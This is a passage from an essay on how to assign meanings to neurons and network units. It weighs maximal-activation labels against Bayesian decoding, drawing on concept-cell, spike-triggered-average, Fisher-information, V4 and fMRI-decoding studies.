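With equal base rates, a decoder picks the preferred stimulus if the unit fires 15 or more spikes, and the rival otherwise. If the rival is 19 times as common, the decoder picks the preferred stimulus only at 19 spikes or more. Each extra spike doubles the odds in favor of the preferred stimulus, so in this model a strong enough response outweighs any difference in base rates.

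### A best guess that is probably wrong

Agreement on the best guess doesn't make the guess likely to be right. Suppose a unit fires to one target stimulus with probability 0.9 and to each of 1,000 other stimuli with probability 0.01, and that all 1,001 are equally common. Once the unit has fired, the probability of the target is

0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000 × 0.01) = 0.9 / 10.9 ≈ 0.083

The target is 90 times more probable than any other single stimulus, so both methods select it. But there is a 92% chance that one of the other stimuli made the unit fire. A decoder with only two options, "the target" and "not the target", should therefore output "not the target".

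If we group the other stimuli as "not the target", their forward probability stays at 0.01, but their base rates add up. The target is still 90 times more likely to make the unit fire, but "not the target" is now 1,000 times more common than the target. Maximal activation and pointwise mutual information both give the target with or without this grouping. Firing makes the target about 83 times more probable (+6.4 bits) and "not the target" slightly less probable (−0.12 bits).

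An experimenter can't make base rates equal for every way of grouping the pictures. Even if every picture is equally common, a larger group has a higher base rate than a smaller one, and the decoder's output depends on which groups we choose.

Confidence also depends on the number of stimuli. Each session of the experiments that revealed concept cells used roughly 90 pictures. With 90 other stimuli instead of 1,000, the target would have a probability of exactly one half. With 10,000 others, the probability would be less than 1%.

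A real neuron shows the same pattern. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a neuron in the hippocampus that responded very selectively to a picture of Stonehenge. This picture accounted for 45% of the neuron's spikes in the session, and the rest came between trials or in response to 11 other pictures. Stonehenge is probably the best single guess for the cause of any one spike, but it is more likely that the spike came during another picture or no picture. A burst of spikes would be much better evidence that the picture was Stonehenge.

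Grouping stimuli can also help a decoder. According to the same review, researchers could tell from the firing of such neurons which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person. If a neuron fires equally to seven equally common photographs of one actress, then when it fires, each photograph has a probability of at most one seventh, but the probability that the patient is looking at the actress is the sum of all seven.

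### How many things a concept cell responds to

A label like "Jennifer Aniston neuron" therefore depends on how many untested stimuli would also have made the neuron fire. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated this number from recordings of 1,425 units in 11 patients, made in the same research programme that found the Aniston neuron.

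They defined a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of all stimuli to which it responds. They began by treating every value of a as equally likely, then updated with Bayes' rule. If a neuron has responded to k pictures out of S, the probability of each value of a is proportional to

aᵏ · (1 − a)^(S − k)

If a neuron responds to exactly one of 100 pictures, the most probable value for the fraction of all stimuli it responds to is 1%, and the average is about 2%. If a typical adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, as Waydo and colleagues assume, a neuron that looked like a grandmother cell in the laboratory could easily respond to hundreds of them.

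That calculation uses only one neuron and leaves out the many neurons in the same session that responded to nothing. The researchers therefore extended it to all the neurons in each of 34 sessions. They counted a response only if it was more than five standard deviations above baseline, and estimated an average sparseness of 0.54%, which means each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 objects. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the estimate was 1.2%. At 0.54%, a typical picture would activate about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in this part of the brain.

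Waydo and colleagues think the true figure could be higher than their estimate, because some of the unresponsive neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons raises the estimate to 0.9%. The true figure could also be lower, because electrodes miss many silent neurons and because the researchers chose pictures that the patients knew, which may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. They consider these last two effects more important, so they treat the estimate as an upper bound.

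I would not, however, apply that bound to the neurons that get labels.

If every unit had a 0.54% chance of responding to each picture, a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures should have about 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 pictures that produce a response. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. The number of pictures fits well, but only about half the predicted number of units responded, so each responsive unit must have responded to about two or more pictures on average, instead of the predicted 1.3. This mismatch suggests that neurons are not all equally selective. Those that respond at all probably respond to more things than the 0.54% average suggests.

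*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* describes a later experiment whose results point the same way. Patients saw 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories of object, and 785 of 4,917 units (16%) responded to at least one picture. If every unit had a sparseness of 0.54%, about 42% should have responded. Either many units respond to very little, or these pictures were less effective than the familiar people and places in the earlier recordings.

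Waydo and colleagues also consider that these neurons may signal how recent or familiar a thing is. A neuron might then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking. It would still respond to the same fraction of things, but there would be far fewer candidates for what made it fire.

If a neuron responds equally to 100 equally common things, its firing gives each of them a probability of at most 1%. Several neurons together can narrow down the candidates much further. Suppose a second neuron also fires, and it responds to 0.54% of things, unrelated to those that make the first neuron fire. On average, fewer than one of the 99 candidates other than the thing actually present would make both neurons fire.

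In practice, decoders have had an easier task because they only had to choose among the pictures in the experiment. In *Decoding Visual Inputs From Multiple Neurons in the Human Temporal Lobe* (2007), Quian Quiroga's group inferred which picture a patient was looking at from the firing of 7.8 units on average. The decoder identified the picture far more often than chance, using about four spikes per neuron between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after the picture appeared. Performance peaked between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds and improved linearly with the number of units. Accounting for correlations between the units did not improve performance, and the decoding generalised to very different images.

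This is good evidence that the spikes of a handful of concept cells are enough to identify a picture from a short list. It doesn't show that the same spikes would be enough to identify it among the tens of thousands of things a patient can recognise.

### The average stimulus before a spike

The clearest proof that the two methods can agree concerns the spike-triggered average. This is a backward quantity because it averages the stimuli that made a neuron fire. For a decoder that knows only that the neuron has fired, it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. But as *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues, 2004) points out, researchers generally interpret it as the neuron's "preferred" stimulus, which is a forward idea.

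Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, proves that this is legitimate under two conditions. Describe each pattern by a list of numbers, x, that gives the contrast of every pixel relative to grey. The first condition is that the neuron adds up the pixels with fixed weights, w, and that its average response depends only on the total:

average response to x = g(w·x)

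Here g can be any function of one number, so it can include a maximum firing rate and a threshold below which the neuron stays silent. The second condition is that the patterns are spherically symmetric, meaning that any two patterns with the same overall contrast, |x|, are equally common. Drawing each pixel's value independently from the same normal distribution satisfies this condition.

The spike-triggered average is then

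Σ_x x · P(x) · g(w·x) / Σ_x P(x) · g(w·x)

To see where the average points, we can pair each pattern x with its mirror image, x*, on the other side of the line through w. The two patterns have the same overall contrast, so they are equally common. They also have the same weighted total, so they produce the same average response. Their parts perpendicular to w cancel, so their sum lies along w. This is true of every pair, so the average also lies along w.

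If g is increasing, patterns with a positive total produce more spikes than their opposites, so the average points towards w and not away from it. Among patterns of a given contrast, the one that points along w has the largest total and so drives the neuron hardest. The decoder's average guess and the preferred stimulus are therefore the same pattern, apart from contrast. The result is older than this proof, and *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) cites a 1968 paper by de Boer and Kuyper for it.

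Chichilnisky also tested whether real neurons fit the model, using cells from the retinas of macaques and salamanders. Chichilnisky estimated a cell's weights and its function g from its responses to one random sequence, then used them to predict its firing in response to another. For one macaque cell, the typical error was 0.384 spikes per time bin. Averaging the cell's responses to nine earlier showings of the same sequence gave an error of 0.382, so the model predicted the firing almost as well as repeating the experiment did. The model did somewhat worse for a second cell. Chichilnisky expects it to fit neurons deeper in the brain less often, because their inputs have already passed through more stages.

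Outside the laboratory, neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so the second condition fails. If the patterns still follow a normal distribution, with covariance matrix C, the average pattern for a given total u is

E[x | w·x = u] = u · Cw / (wᵀCw)

so the spike-triggered average points along Cw instead of w.

Suppose a unit responds to the left of two pixels and ignores the right one, so that w = (1, 0). If the two pixels vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, then Cw = (1, 0.8), and the average shows a right pixel almost as bright as the left one. This is correct as decoding, because the right pixel is usually bright when the unit fires, but it is wrong as a description of what drives the unit.

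The two methods agree here if we compare only patterns that are equally common, which is the earlier condition of equal base rates. A bright left pixel with a grey right one is rare, because the two pixels usually match. Among patterns with the same probability density, the one that activates the unit most lies along Cw, as does the decoder's average.

Researchers can get w by multiplying the average by the inverse of C. Simoncelli and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure, in which researchers transform the stimuli to make them spherically symmetric, calculate the average, and transform that average back.

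This correction can fail badly with natural images, which do not follow a normal distribution. In *Maximally informative dimensions*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek simulated a neuron with known weights and showed it patches of photographs. The corrected average had an overlap of only about 0.14 with the true weights, where 1 would be a perfect match. They had calculated the average from the exact firing probabilities, so neither noise nor too little data caused the failure. Searching directly for the pattern that shared the most information with the spikes gave an overlap of about 0.9.

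The method also fails if g is symmetric, even when the stimuli are ideal. If a neuron responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, in which light and dark are swapped, the two cancel and the average is plain grey. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) shows this with 120,000 simulated stimuli. The correlation between the average and the true weights was 0.990 for a neuron with an increasing g, but 0.061 for a symmetric one.

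The average alone might make the symmetric neuron seem unselective. A researcher can detect its selectivity by comparing, in each direction, how much the stimuli vary before a spike with how much they vary overall. The stimuli that make this neuron fire vary more than usual along w, because they lie far out on both sides. In Dehghani's simulation, this method recovered the weights with a correlation of 0.989.

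The two methods disagree less about the symmetric neuron than they seem to. Maximal activation finds two equally good stimuli, a pattern and its negative, and the backward probability has two equal peaks in the same directions. Only their average is misleading, as the average orientation was for the neuron that responded to faces turned left or right.

### What a wider range of stimuli changes

Researchers often recommend testing a unit on more varied stimuli. This can improve the unit's label, but it doesn't always make the two methods agree more closely.

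Choosing how often each kind of stimulus appears can separate features that usually occur together. Suppose a unit fires to 90% of furry animals and 10% of others, whether or not they have tails. Half of the animals in the stimulus set are furry, and 90% of the furry animals have tails, compared with 10% of the rest. The unit then fires to 82% of animals with tails and 18% of those without, so by either method it looks like a fairly good tail detector. If tails were equally common on furry and other animals, the unit would fire to half of the animals with tails and half of those without.

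The forward probability therefore depends more on base rates than it first appeared to. The probability that a unit fires to a particular picture doesn't depend on how common that picture is. But "animals with tails" is a group of pictures, and the unit's response to the group depends on which animals with tails are in the set. If every furry animal in the set had a tail and no other animal did, no analysis of the responses could separate a response to fur from a response to tails.

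A wider range of stimuli can also make base rates more equal, but only if the experimenter selects the stimuli to do this. Adding a million ordinary photographs mostly adds more of whatever people like to photograph. The experiment with ten objects from each of ten categories balanced those categories, but some other groupings of the same pictures were still unequal.

New stimuli may also activate a unit more strongly than anything in the old set, as the edge of the glass slide did for Hubel and Wiesel. This problem is probably common. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that a neuron's best sound can be very hard to find because most sounds drive most neurons in the auditory cortex only weakly. If an experimenter has tried only a few dozen sounds, the one that drives a neuron most may still drive it weakly. Units in language models raise a similar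 problem, since the texts that activate them most depend on the collection that researchers search.

Adding stimuli does not change how either method ranks the old ones, as long as their relative frequencies stay the same. But it makes a decoder less confident if the unit sometimes fires to the new ones. In the example with 1,000 other stimuli, a larger set would give us more reason to believe that the target was the unit's preferred stimulus, but less reason to infer from the unit's firing that the target was present.

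### Which base rates to use

If base rates can determine what a unit stands for, supporters of decoding need to say which base rates to use. Eliasmith favors the natural ones, while Usher prefers a neutral context.

Usher makes this proposal in reply to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who objected that it is practically impossible to count all the situations an animal could have been in. He answers that his theory requires only knowing which of two probabilities is higher, not their exact values, so nobody has to count every situation.

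If a neutral context means equal base rates, however, the most probable stimulus is always the one with the highest forward probability. When a unit that either fires or stays silent fires, decoding then always gives the same label as maximal activation, though it also shows how confident to be in that label. Equal base rates are also hard to reconcile with the purpose of decoding, which was to find out what the animal could infer. An animal is never in a neutral context, and one that ignored how common things were would often guess badly.

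Natural base rates fit that purpose better, but they vary. Bees may outnumber droneflies in one meadow but not in the next, and a laboratory monkey has seen different things from one in a forest. We would have to choose a place and a period before we could say what a unit meant.

How much base rates matter depends on the unit. If one stimulus is 50 times more likely than any other to make the unit fire, base rates change the best guess only if another stimulus is at least 50 times more common. If two stimuli are equally likely to make it fire, even a slight difference in base rates determines which is the better guess.

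This happens with bees and droneflies in Artiga and Sebastián's example. An insect that triggers the predator's state is a bee 40% of the time, the same probability as before the predator looked. The state therefore carries no information about which of the two insects is present, and the decoder outputs "dronefly" only because of the base rates.

The example gets worse for both methods if the insects evolve. As droneflies spread, fewer of the insects that look like bees can sting, so it may pay predators to attack them anyway. Bees could then benefit from looking less like typical bees, and might end up triggering the state less often than droneflies do. The last two rows of this table suppose that the probability for bees falls to 0.5:

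| Probability that a bee triggers the state | Probability that a dronefly triggers it | Bees as a share of the insects | Probability of a bee once the state is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.36 |

In the last two rows, maximal activation and decoding both imply that the state stands for droneflies. If it stands for bees, as Artiga and Sebastián believe, both methods are wrong, even when the base rates are equal.

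One could accept the result, as Rupert seems inclined to do in his mating case. Artiga and Sebastián reply that accepting it would make it hard to explain both how the animal behaves and why she has such a state.

Another response is that the state represents only the appearance the two insects share. Both methods support this once we group the two together. If the predator also meets beetles and butterflies that rarely trigger the state, then a "bee-looking thing" both drives the state most and is probably present when the state is active.

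Artiga and Sebastián accept that this may be plausible for simple predators, but not for people, who can clearly think about bees, not just things that look like them. A person might still apply the concept "bee" mostly to droneflies if droneflies were common enough. This is a strong objection to a theory of human concepts, but a weaker one to a theory of single units. A person who mistakes a dronefly for a bee can look again, count two wings instead of four, and change their mind. A unit that responds only to an insect's general appearance cannot make that distinction, so "bee-looking thing" seems a fair description of what it detects. But the predator avoids bee-looking things because some of them sting, and neither probability reflects that.

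## Whether a unit tells most at its peak response

Maximal activation defines a unit's meaning by what produces its strongest responses, while a decoder uses every response, including silence. If stimuli A and B are equally common, and a unit usually fires to A and rarely to B, its silence is as good a sign of B as its firing is of A. Maximal activation would still assign a meaning only to the firing.

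One could reply that silence means "not A", which is equivalent to B if there are only two stimuli. This reply helps less with neurons that have graded responses, because their intermediate responses can distinguish between stimuli that their strongest responses cannot.

### Telling neighbouring stimuli apart

Suppose a unit's spikes follow the Poisson model, its tuning curve is f(s) spikes per second, and we count its spikes for T seconds. The probability of n spikes is

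P(n|s) = (T·f(s))ⁿ · e^(−T·f(s)) / n!

To see how sensitive this probability is to a small change in the stimulus, take its natural logarithm and differentiate with respect to s:

d/ds log P(n|s) = [f′(s) / f(s)] · [n − T·f(s)]

Here f′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. The expression averages zero, because the average count is T·f(s). The average of its square is the *Fisher information*, J(s). In the Poisson model, the variance of the count equals its average, so the average of [n − T·f(s)]² is T·f(s), and

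J(s) = T · f′(s)² / f(s)

A steep slope increases the information because a small change in the stimulus then changes the count a lot, while a high firing rate reduces it because the count varies more by chance. The information limits how finely any decoder can tell neighbouring stimuli apart. If a decoder's estimates are right on average, their standard error cannot be smaller than 1/√J(s).

Suppose a unit prefers an orientation of 0 degrees, where it fires 50 spikes per second, and its tuning curve is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees:

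f(s) = 50 · e^(−s²/800)

We count its spikes for 0.2 seconds. At the preferred orientation the curve's slope is zero, so the Fisher information is zero, even though the unit fires 10 spikes on average. The information is greatest about 28 degrees (√2 × 20) to either side, where the unit fires only 3.7 spikes on average and the smallest possible standard error is about 7.4 degrees. The curve is steepest at 20 degrees, but the count varies less further out, so the information peaks beyond that point.

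Even 7.4 degrees is a best case. A decoder with so few spikes may not reach this limit, and it also needs information about which side of the peak the orientation is on, because −28 and 28 degrees produce the same average count.

It would be strange to conclude that the unit means 28 degrees. The Fisher information concerns only the difference between an orientation and its immediate neighbours, and the best place to detect a small difference is often a bad place to detect a large one. Suppose a decoder sees one count of spikes and has to choose between two equally common orientations:

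| The two orientations | Correct at the preferred orientation | Correct 28 degrees from it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees to either side of this point | 50% | 66% |
| This point, and the orientation at right angles to it | over 99.9% | 95% |

Orientations 3 degrees to the left and right of a unit's preferred orientation produce identical responses, so a decoder can only guess which one was shown. But the unit almost never fires to an orientation at right angles to the preferred one, so a single spike is enough to tell the preferred orientation from the perpendicular one.

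Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, simulated similar tasks at several levels of noise. At every level, the steep parts of the curve were best for telling neighbouring stimuli apart, and the peak was best for telling opposite ones apart. They connect this to two experiments that compared the firing of single neurons in MT, an area of the cortex that responds to visual motion, with an animal's decisions about the direction of motion. In Purushothaman and Bradley (2005), the animal had to distinguish similar directions, which favours neurons with a steep slope at those directions. Bosking and Maunsell (2004) used opposite directions, which favours neurons that prefer one of them. Butts and Goldman take such experiments to suggest that only neurons whose tuning suits the task contribute to the decision.

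If that is right, the neurons that matter most for a fine judgement about upward motion are ones that a researcher would label with a different direction. Those labels could still be correct. A neuron that prefers a direction 40 degrees from upward can be useful for judging upward motion because its firing falls off steadily as the motion turns away from its preferred direction.

### Identifying one stimulus among many

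Animals often have to work out which of many stimuli is present, a task that involves both small and large differences. Butts and Goldman measure how well a unit does this for each stimulus. They start with the *specific information* of a response, which is how much it reduces uncertainty about the stimulus:

i(r) = H(S) − H(S|r)

H(S) is the uncertainty in bits before the response and H(S|r) the uncertainty after it. The *stimulus-specific information* of a stimulus is the average of this quantity over the responses that the stimulus produces:

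SSI(s) = Σ_r P(r|s) · i(r)

The stimulus-specific information (SSI) is calculated using the backward probabilities (of each stimulus given a response) to find the uncertainty left after each response, and the forward probabilities (of each response given the stimulus) to average over responses. Averaging the SSI over all stimuli, weighted by their base rates, gives the mutual information.

For the unit in the example, suppose there are 18 equally common orientations, 10 degrees apart:

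| Distance from the preferred orientation | Average spikes | Smallest standard error | Stimulus-specific information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 | unlimited | 1.9 bits |
| 10° | 8.8 | 13.5° | 1.8 bits |
| 20° | 6.1 | 8.1° | 1.5 bits |
| 30° | 3.2 | 7.4° | 1.3 bits |
| 40° | 1.4 | 8.6° | 1.1 bits |
| 60° | 0.1 | 20.0° | 0.8 bits |

By this measure, the unit is most informative about its preferred orientation, even though its Fisher information is zero there. If it fires twelve spikes, the orientation is almost always within 20 degrees of the peak, but if it fires three, the orientation could easily be anywhere between 20 and 40 degrees away on either side.

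Silence is the least informative response, at 0.76 bits, compared with 1.9 bits for ten spikes. But the unit is silent on almost half of the presentations, so silence accounts for nearly a third of the 1.14 bits of mutual information. A description of only the unit's strongest responses omits that third.

Whether a neuron is most informative at its peak response can depend on how noisy it is. Butts and Goldman simulated a neuron whose tuning curve has a standard deviation of 30 degrees. With little noise, its stimulus-specific information was highest 37 degrees from the peak, with a smaller rise at the peak. When they quadrupled the noise, the information was highest at the peak.

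With little noise, a middling response can come only from a narrow range of orientations, because the tuning curve is steep there. With more noise, it could also be a weak response raised by noise or a strong one lowered by it. A response above the neuron's highest average response can occur only when noise raises an already strong response, so it remains a good sign that the orientation is near the peak.

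Some real neurons are most informative at their peak response, and others are most informative on the flanks of their tuning curves. Butts and Goldman used published measurements of orientation-tuned neurons in V1, which fired an average of 39 spikes at the peak. For a neuron with average properties, the preferred orientation had the most stimulus-specific information. For one that fired three times as much, the flanks had slightly more, because the noise in a Poisson count is smaller relative to the average when the average is higher. The cricket has four neurons that respond to wind, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. At the measured noise level, each was most informative about winds 67 degrees from its preferred direction, but with three times the noise, each was most informative about winds from its preferred direction.

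Where a neuron is most informative also depends on the other neurons. Butts and Goldman calculated how much one cricket neuron adds to what the other three already provide. The noise had to be five times the measured level, rather than three, before the neuron added most at the peak of its tuning curve. At three times the measured level, it added most where its tuning curve crossed its neighbours' curves.

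These results are a problem for defining what a unit means by the stimulus it gives the most information about instead of its preferred stimulus. In the Poisson model, counting spikes for three times as long has the same effect as tripling the firing rate. The same V1 neuron would therefore mean its preferred orientation when the counting time is short and an orientation on the flank of its tuning curve when it is longer. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* varies the noise of a model neuron in this way, with counting times from 5 milliseconds to 1 second. The preferred stimulus does not depend on the counting time if firing rates are steady, which is an advantage for a label.

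### Weak responses that carry content

In the bell-curve example, a weak response still indicates how far the stimulus is from the preferred orientation, so one could treat it as a weaker version of the same message. Some units are harder to describe this way.

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied an artificial network trained to recognise people from photographs. They showed it about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people and recorded the responses of the 512 units that make up its final description of a face. The person's identity explained 69% of the variation in a unit's response on average, and at least 66% for every unit. Because there were only about six pictures per person, identity would appear to explain about 16% of the variation by chance even in a unit whose response was unrelated to it,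 but the measured figures are far higher.

The researchers then removed units at random and measured how often the remaining units' responses were more alike for two pictures of the same person than for two pictures of different people, where chance is 50%.

| Units kept | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| 512 | nearly 100% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 72% |

The choice of which units to keep made little difference. The units' responses were also nearly uncorrelated, so the units did not all carry the same information.

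Parde and colleagues point out that a neuroscientist who recorded from one of these units would see it respond strongly to some people and weakly to others, and would call it tuned to the people who produced the strongest responses. They prefer to call the units "identity-separator units", because a fairly low response, combined with the responses of other units, also helps identify the person in the picture. This reading is reasonable, since their measure covers the whole range of responses. But they did not test the low responses separately, so we don't know how much of the separation comes from them.

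A search for preferred stimuli can also miss a lot of the information in these same units. The face's gender explained less than half of one per cent of the variation in a typical unit, so no unit would look tuned to gender, but all 512 units together predicted it correctly for 91% of the pictures.

There is more direct evidence from the visual cortex that low responses carry information of their own. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found that many neurons in the macaque's V1 and V4 fire steadily when the animal looks at a grey screen, and that some features raise this firing while others lower it. They used digital twins to find the photographs that drove each neuron most and least. Lad and colleagues later did the same so that they could describe both extremes in words.

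They separated "sparse" neurons, which respond strongly to a few pictures and hardly at all to the rest, from neurons whose responses spread more evenly above and below the baseline. In V4, 168 of the 205 neurons that the twins predicted well were of the more even kind. For each of these V4 neurons, the least activating pictures resembled one another more than random pictures did, and about as much as the most activating pictures did. This suggests that low responses reflect more than the absence of the preferred feature, since pictures that only lacked that feature should have had little in common.

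For each V4 neuron, Karantzas and colleagues then mapped about 200,000 pictures by their similarity to the neuron's most and least activating pictures. For the more evenly responding neurons, position on the map explained only 23% of the variation in predicted responses on average. When the researchers replaced the least activating pictures with random ones, the map predicted these neurons' responses less well, but the replacement made almost no difference for sparse neurons. So the most activating pictures seem to summarize a sparse neuron's selectivity fairly completely, but they omit something important about the other neurons.

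Most of these results, like those of Lad and colleagues, depend on the twins' predictions. In the published reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer also doubted that the idea was a major conceptual advance, because earlier studies had found that specific complex images suppress neurons.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested the idea on monkeys. They trained models on recordings from V4 and used them to choose, from 500,000 photographs, the ten predicted to excite each neuron most ("preferred") and the ten predicted to excite it least ("anti-preferred"). They then showed these to the monkey in a later session. A typical response to the preferred images was at the 98.5th percentile of the neuron's responses to randomly chosen photographs, and a typical response to the anti-preferred images was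 at about the 5th. Firing was also lower during the anti-preferred images than during the blank grey screen that followed, so these images suppressed the neurons rather than just failing to excite them.

The same researchers came close to directly testing how well preferred stimuli describe a unit. People looked at two photographs, guessed which would produce the larger response in a model of a V4 neuron, and then learned the right answer. Before starting, some saw examples of the neuron's preferred images, some its anti-preferred images, some both, and some neither. Those who saw both did best, while those who saw only the preferred images did about as well as those who saw no examples. But with units from an image-recognition network, the preferred images alone were as useful as both kinds together.

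The test covered only ten model neurons and ten network units, and real neurons' responses were too noisy for people to predict. Still, if what drives a V4 neuron most were a good account of what it does, knowing it should have helped people predict the neuron's responses more than it did.

### What a defender of maximal activation can concede

A defender could accept all of this and say that a unit stands for a dimension, with its preferred stimulus marking one end. This concession barely weakens the defender's position for an idealised V1 neuron. If the neuron fires most to vertical edges and least to horizontal ones, its preferred orientation is enough to work out the rest.

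In V4, a neuron's preferred stimulus does not determine which stimulus it responds to least. Gondur and colleagues compared 219 model neurons and found that those with similar preferred images usually had different anti-preferred ones. Suppose two neurons both respond most to eyes, but branches suppress one and smooth blue surfaces suppress the other. Judged by maximal activation, both would be labeled "eye", even though their responses rank most other pictures differently. To find the dimension along which a neuron's response varies, a researcher would have to study both ends of its range and probably the middle too.

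If a unit stands for a dimension, as the concession allows, each response indicates a position on that dimension, and one has to decode the response to infer the position. Researchers already do this with the blowfly's H1 neuron when they infer a velocity from its spikes. Maximal activation would still identify one end of the dimension, and perhaps determine which end it is named after, but it would no longer provide the content of most responses.

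A smaller concession is to keep the preferred stimulus as the unit's content and treat response strength as a measure of how well the current stimulus matches it. This works for a bell-shaped tuning curve, and probably for sparse neurons. It works less well for a neuron that some stimuli excite and others suppress. For example, the neuron that eyes excite and branches suppress fires more to a blank grey screen than to a branch, even though the screen resembles an eye no more than the branch does.

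The best reply for defenders of the preferred stimulus may be that a response can carry information about something without meaning it. Many units in the face-recognition network carry a little information about gender, but few people would say that each of them means "male" or "female". Supporters of decoding also need a way to exclude such cases. But the reply supports the preferred stimulus only if there is a reason to think that a unit's strongest responses, and not its weaker ones, determine its meaning.

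### Units with no single preferred stimulus

A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if its response depends on a combination of variables. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term in 2013 to describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during a complex task. These neurons combine external variables, such as what is on the screen, with internal ones, and the weight of each variable differs from neuron to neuron.

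The important cases are nonlinear, which means that the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose an animal sees picture A or picture B while doing one of two tasks, all four combinations are equally common, and a unit always produces these numbers of spikes:

| Picture | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 |

The unit fires 6 spikes on average to either picture and 6 in either task, so it has no preferred picture or task. Decoding from the unit alone does no better, because after a response of 10 spikes, pictures A and B are still equally probable, and so are the two tasks. But if we know the task, the spike count determines the picture, so the unit carries one bit about the picture instead of zero.

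A linear mixture would be easier to label. If the unit fired 10 spikes to A in task 1, 2 spikes to B in task 2, and 6 to each of the other two combinations, "A in task 1" would be its only preferred stimulus. However, according to the review, researchers have found little linear mixing in real recordings.

Nonlinear mixtures let later neurons respond in ways they otherwise could not. Suppose a later neuron has to fire for A in task 1 and B in task 2, but not for A in task 2 or B in task 1. It cannot do this by adding one input that depends only on the picture to another that depends only on the task. Its total inputs for the first two combinations would always have the same sum as its total inputs for the other two, so the first two could not both be above its threshold while the other two were below it. With the mixed unit as an input, the problem is trivial. *The prefrontal cortex encodes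 task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes a related advantage, which is that the same group of neurons can carry several variables with little interference when later neurons read out any one of them.

A single label might still fit the mixed unit. If A is the correct picture in task 1 and B is correct in task 2, the unit fires most when the picture is correct for the task. "Correct picture" then describes the unit well by either method, and using this variable removes the two-way tie.

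That depends on the unit's preferred combinations having a simple description. Suppose instead that a unit mixes five variables, each with two values, and responds strongly to 16 of the 32 combinations, with no obvious pattern. We can say exactly what drives the unit and what we can infer from its firing, but both answers may be a list of those 16 combinations, with no word or phrase that covers them all.

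## Whether decodable information must be used by the system

Maximal activation and decoding both rely on correlations that a scientist measures between stimuli and responses. A response can correlate closely with a stimulus and still play no part in the animal's behaviour.

deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, describe an extreme case. Two neurons in the motion area MT respond identically to every stimulus, but one has no axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes to other cells. The two have the same tuning curve and the same preferred stimulus, and a decoder would do equally well with either. Yet no other cell receives the spikes of the neuron without an axon, so deCharms and Zador conclude that if it represents anything, it does so only for the experimenter.

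An unread letter still has a meaning because people use the language it is written in. Nothing comparable gives a neuron's activity a meaning, so unread letters don't show that this activity can mean something when the rest of the network doesn't use it.

### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that neuroscientists often wrongly assume that if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They call this assumption the "decoder's dictum". They focus mainly on fMRI, brain imaging that measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In a typical study, people look at stripes at two orientations, and researchers train a classifier on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each voxel's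 signal by a weight, adds the results, and chooses an orientation based on whether the total exceeds a threshold.

A reasonable argument for the dictum is that if a pattern represents something, the rest of the brain must be able to extract that information. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, so it could probably extract whatever a linear classifier can. When looking for representations, researchers avoid more flexible classifiers because these might extract information that the brain could not.

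Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "greedy" as well, since they will use any difference that separates the two sets of patterns. V1 does represent orientation, and linear classifiers decode orientation from it well, but nobody is sure how. Voxels are too coarse to separate the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation. The classifier may be using a slight excess of one kind of column in some voxels, an unevenness in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. If either of the last two explanations is right, the classifier is decoding orientation from something other than the orientation columns.

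The results for motion are stronger evidence against the dictum. In a study by Seymour and colleagues, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, the human motion area, even though most cells in V5/MT+ signal direction and fewer than half of those in V1 do. Failure to decode information is no more reliable as evidence that the information is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not decode a face's identity from fMRI of the macaque's anterior face regions, even though single-neuron recordings show that identity strongly affects activity there.

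An obvious fix is to count only decodable information that predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked people to tell shapes apart and could decode the shape's category from two parts of the visual cortex. In the lateral occipital cortex, they could decode it only on trials that the person got right. In early visual cortex, they could decode it equally well whether the person was right or wrong, which suggests that people did not use the information there to answer.

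Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient. Activity in an early area may predict what a person does even if later areas have to transform the information it carries before they can use it. They propose using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, in a standard model of decisions, people are slower to classify things that lie near the boundary between two categories. Carlson and Ritchie found that people did respond more slowly to objects whose activity patterns lay nearer the classifier's boundary.

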